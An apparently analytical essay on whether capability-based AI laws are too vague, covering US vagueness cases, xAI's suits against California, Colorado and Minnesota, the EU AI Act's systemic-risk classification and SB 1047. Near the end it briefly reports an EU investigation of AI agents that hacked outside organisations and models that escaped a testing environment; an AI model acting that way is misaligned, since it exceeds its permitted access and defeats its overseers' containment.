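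This is close to the philosophers' distinction between ignorance and vagueness, and it separates capability definitions that otherwise look similar. Suppose a statute covered any model that could break into at least half of 40 named practice networks without human help, using specified software and no more than $1,000 of computing per attempt. One team might measure a success rate of 45 percent and another 55 percent. Under *Williams*, the statute would not be vague, because the teams disagree about a fact the statute specifies, and further testing could narrow the gap. If the statute instead referred to "high levels of performance", the teams could agree that the success rate was 50 percent and still disagree about whether the law applied.

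*Williams* therefore answers complaints about the difficulty of testing more fully than complaints about words such as "high". "High" is less subjective than "annoying", since it describes measurable performance and not somebody's reaction, but it does not set a cut-off. Similarly, the contractors in *Connally* could measure wages to the cent, but the law did not specify which wage mattered.

Another weakness of the comparison is that an AI developer may have to discover, before release, a fact about its model that nobody yet knows. In *Williams*, the relevant fact was the belief or intention of the person bound by the law, who knew it better than anyone else, so the difficulty of proof fell mostly on the prosecutor. Scalia's safeguard is also weaker here, since the government usually has to prove a civil violation only on the balance of probabilities. A developer whose test results fall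 on both sides of the threshold might avoid a criminal conviction but still be fined.

### Estimating a matter of degree

Defenders can cite *Nash v. United States* (1913) in support of the word "high" itself. The government had prosecuted men in the turpentine and rosin trade for conspiring to restrain and monopolise it. In 1911, the Supreme Court had interpreted the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. The defendants argued that this made guilt depend on a question of degree about which honest people could differ.

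Justice Holmes agreed that it did, but saw no constitutional problem. He wrote that in law "a man's fate" often depends on guessing correctly how a jury will later judge a matter of degree. Someone whose dangerous act kills another person may be guilty of murder, manslaughter or nothing, depending on how much danger was apparent. On this reasoning, a developer can be expected to judge whether its model performs at a high level and to accept the risk of being wrong.

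Holmes's homicide example relied on common experience. Most adults have a fair idea of how dangerous it is to fire a gun towards a crowd, and a jury will have roughly the same idea. People have much less shared experience of how far a given score on a hacking test translates into real attacks.

Holmes recognised a limit to his argument a year later, in *International Harvester v. Kentucky* (1914). Kentucky let businesses combine to set prices as long as they did not charge more or less than the goods' "real value", which the state's courts defined as the market price under fair competition and normal conditions. Holmes ruled for the company because sellers would have had to guess what customers would have paid if the market had been different in ways nobody could specify, and he thought this was more than people could do.

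That ruling is a problem for the Future of Life Institute's bill, because how power engineers would react to an imagined attack is as hypothetical as how customers would behave in the imaginary market of the Kentucky case. The bill's defenders would do better to rely on *Nash* when defending judgments about what the model itself does in a test.

### Developers at the frontier make poor challengers

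A company can lose a vagueness challenge even if the law is unclear for other companies. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) concerned a federal law that set a penalty of up to 15 years in prison for giving "training" or "expert advice or assistance" to a foreign terrorist organisation. The plaintiffs wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. An appeals court had held the terms vague after considering other activities they might cover.

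The Supreme Court told lower courts to look at what the plaintiffs planned to do. Congress had defined "training" as teaching a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge, and the Court thought lessons in using international law clearly qualified. People whose own conduct a law plainly covers cannot complain that they lacked notice, even when that conduct is speech. The challengers therefore lost on vagueness even though prison and free speech were both at stake, which made the case much harder for the government than one about fining a technology company would be.

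A challenge to a capability definition is likely to run into this rule. The developers with most reason to sue are those with the strongest models, and a company that advertises the best hacking scores in the industry would struggle to argue that it did not know whether those scores were high. The company with 8 × 10^24 operations and middling test results would be a better plaintiff. If it won an as-applied challenge, it would escape the duty, but the law would still bind the leading developers. The regulator might accept that result, since the leading developers' models are the main concern.

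*Johnson* makes the government's position less secure. Under *Johnson*, one clear case does not save a vague clause, which seems to conflict with the *Hoffman Estates* rule that a law must be vague in every application to be struck down as a whole. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states, considered the conflict in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), where people on the government's No Fly List argued that the criteria for listing them were vague. The court found the criteria clear enough as applied to them and held that someone who loses on that point ordinarily cannot challenge the law as a whole. It treated *Johnson* as an exception. Many leading AI developers have their headquarters in California and would probably sue there. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has already cited *Kashem* in support of a vagueness claim, although the government won *Kashem*.

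### "Unfair" data security

The nearest precedent from technology regulation is *FTC v. Wyndham*, a 2015 decision by the federal appeals court in Philadelphia. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and obtained payment card information for more than 619,000 customers. The Federal Trade Commission sued, alleging that the company's weak security was an "unfair" practice. Wyndham replied that the Commission had never published rules on the security a hotel must have.

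Wyndham wanted the "ascertainable certainty" that General Electric had received in the PCB case. The court refused because that demanding standard applies when judges defer to an agency's reading of the law, and here they would interpret the statute themselves. The company was entitled only to fair notice that its conduct could fall within the statute, which required it to weigh the likely harm to consumers against the cost of better protection. The court acknowledged that this would leave borderline cases but did not think Wyndham's was one, because the Commission alleged that the company had stored card numbers in readable text, omitted firewalls at critical points and been hacked repeatedly. The Commission had also issued a guide to data security in 2007 and published its complaints against other firms.

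*Wyndham* suggests that a broad AI statute can survive without detailed rules, and that informal guidance still helps. It also makes the PCB case less useful to AI companies. If a state attorney general sues under a capability statute and asks the court to interpret it afresh, a developer may struggle to argue that it was entitled to certainty about the attorney general's own interpretation.

One difference between Wyndham and an AI developer supports the critics. Everybody agreed that the statute covered the hotel group, which could have reduced its risk of violating it by buying more security. A developer unsure whether its model meets a capability threshold cannot easily make the model less capable without making the product worse. It can comply voluntarily, which may be inexpensive if the duty is to publish a safety report. But if the statute imposes liability for harm, there may be no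 precaution that removes the risk of being covered.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

Courts have begun to apply these principles to AI laws in suits xAI has brought against state attorneys general. Two, in California and Colorado, include a vagueness claim. Neither concerns a capability trigger, so they show how judges approach vagueness in AI laws but do not decide whether a word such as "high" is clear enough.

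The California case, *X.AI v. Bonta*, is about AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop them. The summary must cover 12 topics, such as who owns the data and whether it includes personal information. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to systems released since 2022, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site. It has no company-size threshold, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, and it leaves penalties to other laws.

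xAI argued that the law never defines "dataset" or "data point". A dataset could be a single collection from one website, or everything publicly available on the internet. The company said it could not tell whether the summary had to be "100 words or 100 pages", or whether it could answer the question about intellectual property with a simple yes. The statute introduces its list of topics with the words "including, but not limited to", so a developer that covered all 12 might still have left something out. The statute also refers in one place to data used to train a system and in another to data used in its "development", which xAI regarded as a much larger category.

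On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction that would have stopped California from enforcing the law against xAI during the case. To get the injunction, xAI had to show that it was likely to win. Extracts from the ruling appear in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog mostly by law professors. Bernal accepted that "high-level summary" was not perfectly clear on its own, but said the list of topics made it clearer. He noted that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint and had not alleged that people in the industry found it ambiguous. He also reasoned that an incomplete list was probably enough, because Ninth Circuit decisions had upheld criteria with no list of factors at all.

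Bernal left other questions open. He said that distinguishing "training" data from "development" data would require evidence about what the legislature intended and how the industry uses the terms. xAI had also asked whether the law covers systems that a developer licenses from somebody else. This was its only complaint about which systems the law covers, so it came closest to a complaint about a capability threshold. Bernal declined to answer because xAI had not alleged that it had any such systems. He treated the challenge as purely as-applied, although the company's motion had also attacked the law on its face, so xAI had to be facing the problem itself.

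The court repeatedly faulted xAI for not giving specifics. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes a passage of the order criticising the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. A developer challenging a capability definition would therefore do well to file its own test results and explain why they put its model near the definition's boundary. Filing them could be uncomfortable, because the results might be commercially valuable and would show the regulator how capable the model is.

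A state might also use Bernal's treatment of "dataset" against a developer that called a capability term meaningless. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability, and the company decides on safeguards according to them. The state could argue that a developer that sorts its own models this way understands the idea well enough. The developer could fairly reply that its private definition of "High" need not match the legislature's.

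xAI did win on one point that would help other developers. California argued that the company had no standing to sue, meaning no sufficient stake in the dispute. PPC Land reports that Bernal disagreed, because xAI had published only a limited summary, wanted to disclose no more, and faced a state that would not promise to leave it alone. A developer that openly declined to comply with a capability statute might likewise get into court before any fine.

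xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyers where the state's power to demand information ends. The question goes to the most doubtful part of Bernal's reasoning, since a list that officials can extend gives a developer no obvious stopping point. The disclosure duty remains in force and Bernal has paused the case in his own court. A ruling for xAI might rest on free speech and leave vagueness alone, particularly as Bernal thought the company had a "distinct possibility" of winning its speech claim.

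### Colorado and Minnesota

In April 2026 xAI also sued Colorado, and its claims again included vagueness. The state's AI Act required developers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, important decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. Coverage depended on use, so the same language model could be high-risk when a bank used it to assess borrowers but not when a novelist used it to check spelling. A firm might reasonably be unsure what makes a factor "substantial", but it would not need to know how powerful its model was to tell whether the Act applied.

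The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April with a different argument, based on equal protection, that does not depend on whether the Act is vague. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains that the department objected to the Act's exemption for systems used to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", which it said authorised unequal treatment without the justification the Constitution requires. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes a department official accusing the state of forcing a "radical, far left worldview" on technology companies.

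The parties then agreed to wait, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. xAI would ask for an injunction only after the state's attorney general had finished writing rules under the Act, and the state would not enforce the Act against xAI until the court had decided. This agreement fits the reasoning in *Hoffman Estates* because it gave officials a chance to clarify the law before a judge considered whether it was too vague. Colorado has since replaced the statute, which removed most of the reason for a decision on vagueness, because courts do not normally rule on the wording of a repealed law.

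A later xAI suit concerns a Minnesota law that comes closer to a capability trigger. The law bars companies from letting users generate realistic images that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photograph of an identifiable person. The penalty can reach $500,000. Whether the law applies depends on what a product can do for its users, but it covers only one function and sets no general level of ability. A company can check for that function by trying to produce such an image. People may still argue over "realistic", but far less than they would over a "high" level of performance.

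xAI did not plead vagueness against Minnesota. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page that tracks the case, lists only First Amendment claims, including overbreadth, which is the complaint that a law covers too much speech. A federal judge refused an injunction on 4 September 2026, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law before suing, and did not discuss whether the law was constitutional. The federal appeals court then paused enforcement on 2 October with a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny reported in *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

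## Legal certainty in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine companies that breach the AI Act's duties for models with "high-impact capabilities". A company could argue that this phrase is too unclear to satisfy the principle of legal certainty. European judges take that principle seriously, but they have long accepted imprecise laws, particularly when the laws apply to professionals.

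### What the principle can do

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, began drawing the principle of legal certainty from the legal traditions of the member states in the early 1960s. No article of the EU treaties sets out the principle, but the Court now treats it as part of the rule of law. It ranks above ordinary legislation, including the AI Act.

The Court can annul a measure. In *France v Commission* (1993), it annulled a Commission text that gave member states new reporting duties without naming the treaty provision that authorised them. Judges can also leave a rule in force but read it narrowly, or refuse to let an authority punish anyone under it. In *Könecke* (1984), a German agency had released a deposit to a meat company and later wanted an equivalent sum as a penalty. The Court held that even a non-criminal penalty needs "a clear and unambiguous legal basis", and the agency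 had none. In *Heinrich* (2009), the Court refused to enforce an unpublished list of banned cabin baggage against an air passenger.

An AI company would have a better chance of escaping a fine than of having the definition annulled. In *Belgium v Commission* (2005), the Court rejected Belgium's challenge to a regulation on employment subsidies. It said that some uncertainty is inherent in legal rules, and that a rule fails only if it is so ambiguous that people cannot resolve their doubts about it with sufficient certainty.

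A developer that objects to the AI Act as too vague would probably have to wait for a Commission decision before it could challenge the Act in court. Private parties can rarely challenge EU legislation directly, and the time limit for challenging the AI Act expired in 2024. A company can instead challenge a decision addressed to it, such as a fine, and argue that the provision behind the decision is invalid. In the United States, by contrast, xAI was able to sue before California had taken any action against it.

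A separate rule, found in Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, requires the law to define offences and penalties before anyone commits them. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which enforces the Convention, is not an EU body, but EU judges must interpret the Charter right as giving at least as much protection as the Convention right. Article 49 applies only to punishment, whereas legal certainty applies to any rule or decision, including one that merely classifies a model. For punishment, Article 49 is the stricter of the two because it forbids retroactive offences, retroactive increases in penalties, and the stretching of an offence by analogy.

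Under the AI Act's timetable, the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the power to fine their providers was deferred until August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service. A company that ignored the duties in spring 2026 was breaking a clear law, so it could not complain of legal uncertainty. But Article 49 of the Charter would probably stop the Commission from fining it for a breach that had ended by July, because no fine existed at the time.

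This assumes that the Act's fines count as criminal, although the Commission imposes them without a criminal trial. European courts give more weight to a penalty's purpose and severity than to its label. In *Menarini v. Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights treated a €6 million competition fine as criminal under the Convention's fair trial guarantees.

### How much a professional must foresee

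The test for whether a law is clear enough comes from *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979). The newspaper planned an article on how the British company Distillers had come to sell thalidomide, a drug that had caused severe deformities in babies. Parents were suing Distillers, so the Attorney General obtained an injunction on the ground that the article would be contempt of court. The European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions on expression only if they are "prescribed by law". The newspaper argued that the judge-made rules on contempt were too uncertain to qualify.

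The Strasbourg court held that people must be able to find the law and to foresee the consequences of their actions, "if need be with appropriate advice", to a degree that is reasonable in the circumstances. It did not require absolute certainty, because it thought this was unattainable and that pursuing it would likely make the law too rigid to keep up with events. The contempt rules passed this test, but the newspaper won because the judges decided by eleven votes to nine that the ban was not necessary in a democratic society.

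*Cantoni v. France* (1996) applied the test to a seller who was unsure whether a legal definition covered his product, a problem much like an AI developer's. French law allowed only pharmacists to sell medicines, and it defined a medicine partly by whether a product was presented as preventing or curing disease. Michel Cantoni managed a supermarket that sold vitamin C, antiseptic alcohol and similar products, and prosecutors charged him with selling medicines illegally. Trial courts had disagreed about whether products like his met the definition.

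The judges ruled against Cantoni. They said that definitions by category often have grey areas at the edges, and that these do not breach Article 7 if the law is "sufficiently clear in the large majority of cases". How much a law must spell out depends on its subject and on who has to obey it. Professionals are used to being very cautious in their work, so they can be expected to take special care in assessing its risks. With advice, Cantoni should have realised that he ran a real risk of prosecution.

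The Cantoni judgment makes it harder for a developer whose model is near the boundary of a capability definition to object that the definition is unclear. American critics of such definitions emphasise the innocent firm that cannot tell whether a law covers it. Cantoni was in nearly that position, but the court upheld his conviction because the definition was clear enough when applied to other people's products. A developer also has more engineers and lawyers than a supermarket manager like Cantoni to help it work out whether the law applies.

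But a lawyer could have told Cantoni that France's highest court for criminal cases, the Court of Cassation, had consistently sided with the pharmacists. The Strasbourg judges relied on those rulings. An AI company's lawyer has no comparable judgments on what it means to "match" the most advanced models.

### "Serious negligence" and a cartel's consultant

In *Intertanko* (2008), the Court of Justice considered an EU directive that required member states to penalise ships that discharged oil or other pollutants intentionally, recklessly or by "serious negligence". The directive did not define serious negligence. Intertanko, an association of tanker owners, and other shipping groups argued that nobody could tell where it began, and that each country might draw the line differently.

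The Court upheld the directive. It reasoned that legislators cannot list every careless act at sea in advance, and that all the member states' legal systems already used the concept of negligence. It then supplied its own definition, a patent breach of a duty of care that the person could and should have met, given their knowledge and abilities. A court could uphold the term "high-impact capabilities" in the same way by defining it, for example by ruling that a model must equal the leading models on most kinds of task.

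The other half of the reasoning helps the Commission less. Lawyers could consult centuries of cases about negligence, while "high-impact capabilities" is a term the AI Act introduced. National parliaments also had to turn the shipping directive into domestic law, which gave them a chance to make it more precise. The AI Act is a regulation, so its wording binds companies directly, without that step.

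*AC-Treuhand* (2015) makes that missing history less important. AC-Treuhand was a Zurich consultancy that organised meetings for producers of heat stabilisers, which are additives for plastics, and helped them run two price-fixing cartels. It did not make or sell stabilisers itself. The Commission fined it a total of €348,000 under the EU's ban on agreements that restrict competition. The consultancy argued that it could not have foreseen the fines, because no EU court had yet applied the ban to a company outside the market concerned. Advocate General Wahl, who advised the Court on the case, recommended cancelling them.

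The Court upheld the fines. It accepted that judges may clarify an offence case by case, as long as the result was reasonably foreseeable when the company acted. Although the words "agreement" and "concerted practice" were broad, AC-Treuhand should have expected, after taking advice if necessary, that its conduct might be unlawful. The first AI developer fined under the Act therefore could not win merely because it was the first. It would have a better argument if the wording gave no indication of how the rule would be applied. AC-Treuhand had knowingly helped competitors fix prices, which most business people would recognise as risky, whereas training a capable model is not suspicious in itself.

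In *Schenker* (2013), the Court of Justice held that freight companies could be fined for a price agreement even though they had relied on a law firm's opinion that it was lawful. Under *Cantoni* and *Schenker* together, a developer has to pay for an opinion on whether its model is covered and bear the risk that the opinion is wrong.

### What a provider knows, and when

The AI Act's duties fall on the "provider", usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. A model enters the systemic-risk class once it has high-impact capabilities, without any official decision. At that point the provider knows its own test results and whatever its rivals have published, but not which rivals its model should be compared with.

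EU legislators acknowledged in *Recital 111* of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that a model's full range of capabilities "could be better understood" after its release. Carey goes too far in inferring that nobody can determine before release whether a model has high-impact capabilities. A provider can learn a great deal beforehand, but it may owe duties before its knowledge is complete.

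The presumption at 10^25 operations gives providers much earlier warning. Companies plan large training runs and reserve computing power months ahead, so a provider planning a run of 3 × 10^25 operations knows before it starts that the presumption will apply. Providers near the threshold could still be surprised, because the total includes computation used to produce synthetic data and to fine-tune the model (further training that adapts a finished model). The company with 8 × 10^24 operations would cross the threshold if it used another 2.5 × 10^24 on such work before release.

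A provider must then notify the Commission. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of this part of the Act, gives the deadline as two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". This deadline is easy to apply to a training run that crosses the threshold, but much harder to apply to a model below it, because the duty to notify depends on high-impact capabilities and not on the presumption. If engineers get one excellent test result on Monday and a mediocre one on Thursday, neither the company nor the Commission can easily tell when the two weeks began.

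When it submits its notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The presumption is therefore rebuttable, with the burden on the provider. The provider might show that an inefficient training run produced a weak model despite heavy computation. At this stage it does not know how the Commission will weigh its evidence, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. The article also creates no procedure for a provider below the threshold to obtain a ruling that its model is not covered.

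The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes designation as a way to reach models whose impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced ones. The criteria in Annex XIII include the numbers of parameters and users, the size and quality of the training data, the computation used, benchmark performance, autonomy and access to tools. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market because of its reach. A model with fairly ordinary capabilities could therefore be designated because it is popular.

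A provider can count its model's parameters and its customers long before any decision, but it cannot know how much weight the Commission will give each criterion. The provider has the right to be heard before the Commission adopts a decision that harms it. From the date of designation, it knows that the systemic-risk duties apply.

A provider whose model has been designated as posing systemic risk may request a reassessment after six months at the earliest. According to Hannes Snellman, the request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. A provider that has since removed a dangerous ability from its model could use this procedure. One that thinks the Commission was wrong from the start has no new reason to offer, so it has to go to court within about two months. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk,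 subject to the protection of trade secrets, so rivals will eventually have examples to learn from.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently", so an honest provider that made a reasonable mistake about its model has a defence. The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine and do not have to defer to the Commission on the amount.

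Some fines do not depend on the unclear definition of high-impact capabilities. The German report *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"; Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission can also fine a provider for answering a formal request with false, incomplete or misleading information, or for refusing access to its model. A provider unsure whether its model meets the definition can still tell whether it is answering truthfully. The Commission can use these powers to collect evidence for a designation without first proving that the model belongs in the class.

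### A legal category made of uncertainty

Carey's main objection is that the Act "institutionalises" uncertainty about advanced AI instead of removing it. Legislators did not know what harm general-purpose models might cause, so they wrote "systemic risk" into the law as a placeholder. In finance, where the term is older, regulators can study how one bank's failure spreads to others. The risks of AI models are more speculative and depend on how society uses them.

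The Act also lets the Commission revise the numerical threshold, the benchmarks and the designation criteria as technology changes. Carey argues that companies can therefore predict the procedure for drawing the line but not where the line will be. Borrowing from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, Carey compares the 10^25 threshold to an empty formula, which looks like a decision but postpones the real one because it does not identify the risks the law is meant to prevent.

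That criticism combines two complaints, that the threshold is a poor proxy for risk and that it is legally uncertain. If 10^25 is a bad proxy, a company might argue that the rule is disproportionate, but it can hardly argue that it did not know what the threshold was. Carey's complaint about legal certainty is more persuasive against the capability definition, which applies even where the threshold does not.

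Carey's second concern is that private companies supply much of the law's content. The Act requires providers in the systemic-risk class to assess and reduce risks but leaves the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. More than a thousand participants, including the companies it would govern, contributed to the Code. Carey thinks that developers, who have most of the expertise, will favour risks that engineers can measure. As evidence, Carey notes that a draft of the Code took risks to fundamental rights off the list that every provider had to consider and put them on a list of further possibilities.

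This bears more on what a covered company must do than on whether it is covered. Developers have some influence over coverage, because the definition compares a model with capabilities "recorded" in the leading models, and the leading developers run and publish many of the tests. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, writes that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has little power over the definitions it works with, and that providers' own criteria still partly determine what "frontier" means. A rival's decision to publish a new score might therefore affect a small company's legal position.

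In *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, Khutsishvili (2025) makes nearly the opposite criticism, that the Act's categories look too settled. She argues that the Act assumes risk grows with a model's capabilities, when much of the danger depends on where people deploy the model and who supervises it. She would treat the categories as provisional and revise them often. That might produce better policy, but it would make Carey's problem worse, since a company cannot plan around a category that officials expect to change.

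### What the Commission would say in reply

The Commission could answer that a provider has three sources of guidance besides the definition. The presumption gives most developers of very large models notice before training, guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act, and individual decisions settle the remaining cases. The Commission published the guidelines in July 2025 partly to give businesses more clarity after complaints about the burden of the Act, according to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

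The European Commission's introductory page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, describes the guidelines as not legally binding but says they will guide enforcement. They may protect companies more than this suggests. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a heating-pipe cartel, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from its own published guidelines in a particular case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. If the guidelines placed a certain kind of model outside the class, a provider that had relied on them would have a good defence to a fine.

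The guidelines cover counting computation in much more detail than measuring capability, which is unfortunate for companies below the threshold. *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, a client alert from the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the Commission gave indicative criteria but no exhaustive list or method for determining systemic risk. More detail may be slow to arrive, since the Commission has "de-prioritized" the criteria for designating models with systemic risk, according to an internal document reported in Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a summary of the same document, adds that it was unclear whether this meant no criteria would appear that year.

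The reply is therefore convincing for a provider whose training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations and for one that the Commission has designated. It is weaker for a provider that has neither crossed the threshold nor received a decision, because that provider has only the definition and some general guidance to rely on. The Code of Practice does not fill this gap, because it helps providers already in the class show that they are meeting their duties, and even for them it creates no legal presumption of compliance. Only formal EU standards could create one, and the European Parliament's research service reports that as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

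### A leading model trained below the threshold

Suppose a company uses distillation to train a model with 6 × 10^24 operations, and the model equals the three strongest models on sale in nearly every public test. On the wording of Article 51, this model is in the systemic-risk class and its provider should have notified the Commission, because staying below the threshold avoids only the presumption. Lawyers do not entirely agree on this. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a client briefing, calls it "quite conceivable" that a highly disruptive model below the threshold could be completely outside the systemic-risk rules.

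The firm's prediction may still be right in practice, since the Commission might not notice the model or might hesitate to act without settled benchmarks. The firm could also cite the briefing as evidence that competent advisers doubted whether the rules applied to it. However, the applicant in *Cantoni* lost even though French trial courts had disagreed.

A court applying *Cantoni* would probably find that the company could have foreseen that the Act covered it. The company is a professional developer, the Act is public, and a model that equals all the leaders is a clear case under almost any reading of "match". If the company announced at launch that its model was as good as the best in the world, it would struggle to argue that it did not know it might be covered. Under *AC-Treuhand*, the lack of earlier enforcement of the definition would not make its application unforeseeable.

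The result changes if the model equals the leaders at writing software but is well behind them in biology, mathematics and foreign languages. A lawyer could then argue either way, and no judgment or guideline favours one answer. *Cantoni* suggests that the definition would still be valid, because other models would be clearly inside or outside it. But *Könecke* requires a clear basis for a penalty, and it would be hard to call the company negligent for choosing one of two reasonable readings. A court would probably uphold the definition but annul any fine.

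The Commission could avoid this risk by designating the model first and fining the company only for what it did afterwards. In *Zalando v Commission* (2025), the General Court, which hears challenges to Commission decisions, upheld a designation under another EU technology law. The Commission had designated Zalando, an online fashion shop, as a "very large online platform", a status for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Zalando sells its own stock as well as other sellers' goods, and argued that only people who saw the other sellers' listings should count. It could not separate them from its other visitors, so the court let the Commission count all of its roughly 83 million users. The court also rejected Zalando's argument that the rules breached legal certainty.

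In *Zalando*, the statute set a number, and the dispute was about how to count. A designation based on Annex XIII would require the Commission to explain why several unweighted criteria, taken together, put a model in the class. EU courts usually allow the Commission some latitude in technical assessments but check that its reasoning is consistent and rests on accurate facts. The provider might win if the Commission had not designated a rival's model with similar results.

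Designating first would be fairer to the provider, but it would leave a gap in protection. The Act imposes the systemic-risk duties as soon as a model has high-impact capabilities, which may be months before the Commission has enough evidence to designate it. If the Commission never fined anyone for that period, a developer below the threshold would have little reason to notify the Commission.

### Enforcement since August 2026

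The Commission has begun by requesting information from providers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their specific duties. A company that received these questions learned how the AI Office was treating its model, but the questions were not a formal designation. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers received requests, mostly companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office.

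As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any designation since its enforcement powers began, and no EU court appears to have ruled on the classification rules. The threshold seems to have stayed at 10^25. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission planned to brief member states on an update. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months and that the Commission had still not committed to an update. Raising the threshold would free some companies from the presumption but leave more of them to rely on the capability definition alone.

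The first court case may concern uncertainty about when a model becomes subject to the Act. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If either company relied on that exclusion, the judges might not need to decide what "high-impact" means.

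## Whether a developer can know what its model can do

American and European courts expect a company to work out, with legal advice if necessary, whether a law applies to it. Under a capability-triggered duty, the company also has to find out what its model can do. How much it can find out depends on when it needs the answer.

### Before training

An early version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), from April 2024, would have required a developer to decide before training a model whether it could make a "positive safety determination". The developer could make one only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a "hazardous capability" or come close to having one.

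A model had a hazardous capability if it would make certain disasters much easier to cause, such as a biological attack with mass casualties or cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts trained the model further or modified it in other ways. The developer therefore had to predict, before building the model, what it would be able to do and what outside experts could do with it.

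Before training a model, developers can forecast its pretraining loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, and they know roughly how fast recent models have improved. Both are useful, but developers can't tell from either whether the model will be able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The bill offered an easier route for less ambitious models, which didn't help a company trying to build the strongest model in the world. A developer could make the determination if its model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", and would be no more capable overall.

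Even so, a developer that could not predict its model's abilities would have known what to do. Coverage depended mainly on training compute, and the determination exempted a developer from duties that otherwise applied. Without one, the developer had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety protocol and test the model after training. A developer in doubt could have complied with these duties. That might have been expensive, but the developer would have had a weaker vagueness claim than one that cannot tell whether it has any duties.

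One provision was harder to defend. It barred a developer from starting to train a model if an "unreasonable risk" remained that somebody could use its hazardous capabilities to cause grave harm. A developer unsure whether such a risk remained could safely comply only by giving up the model.

Under the bill, a developer that made the determination wrongly but in good faith remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties. This protection would not have covered a developer whose customers discovered the dangerous ability six months later.

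By June, the California Legislature had made the determination optional and replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "reasonable assurance", which it specified did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". The version that reached Governor Newsom dropped the determination and instead required developers to assess a model before using or releasing it, when the model would already exist and could be tested.

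### Measuring a finished model

Testing a finished model replaces a forecast with a measurement, but the measurement can be very imprecise. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes one of the best-known capability measures, the time horizon. METR gives a model software tasks and compares its results with the time that skilled people need for the same tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the results, which one can write as

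p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 14.5 hours. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of horizons consistent with the results, ran from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail.

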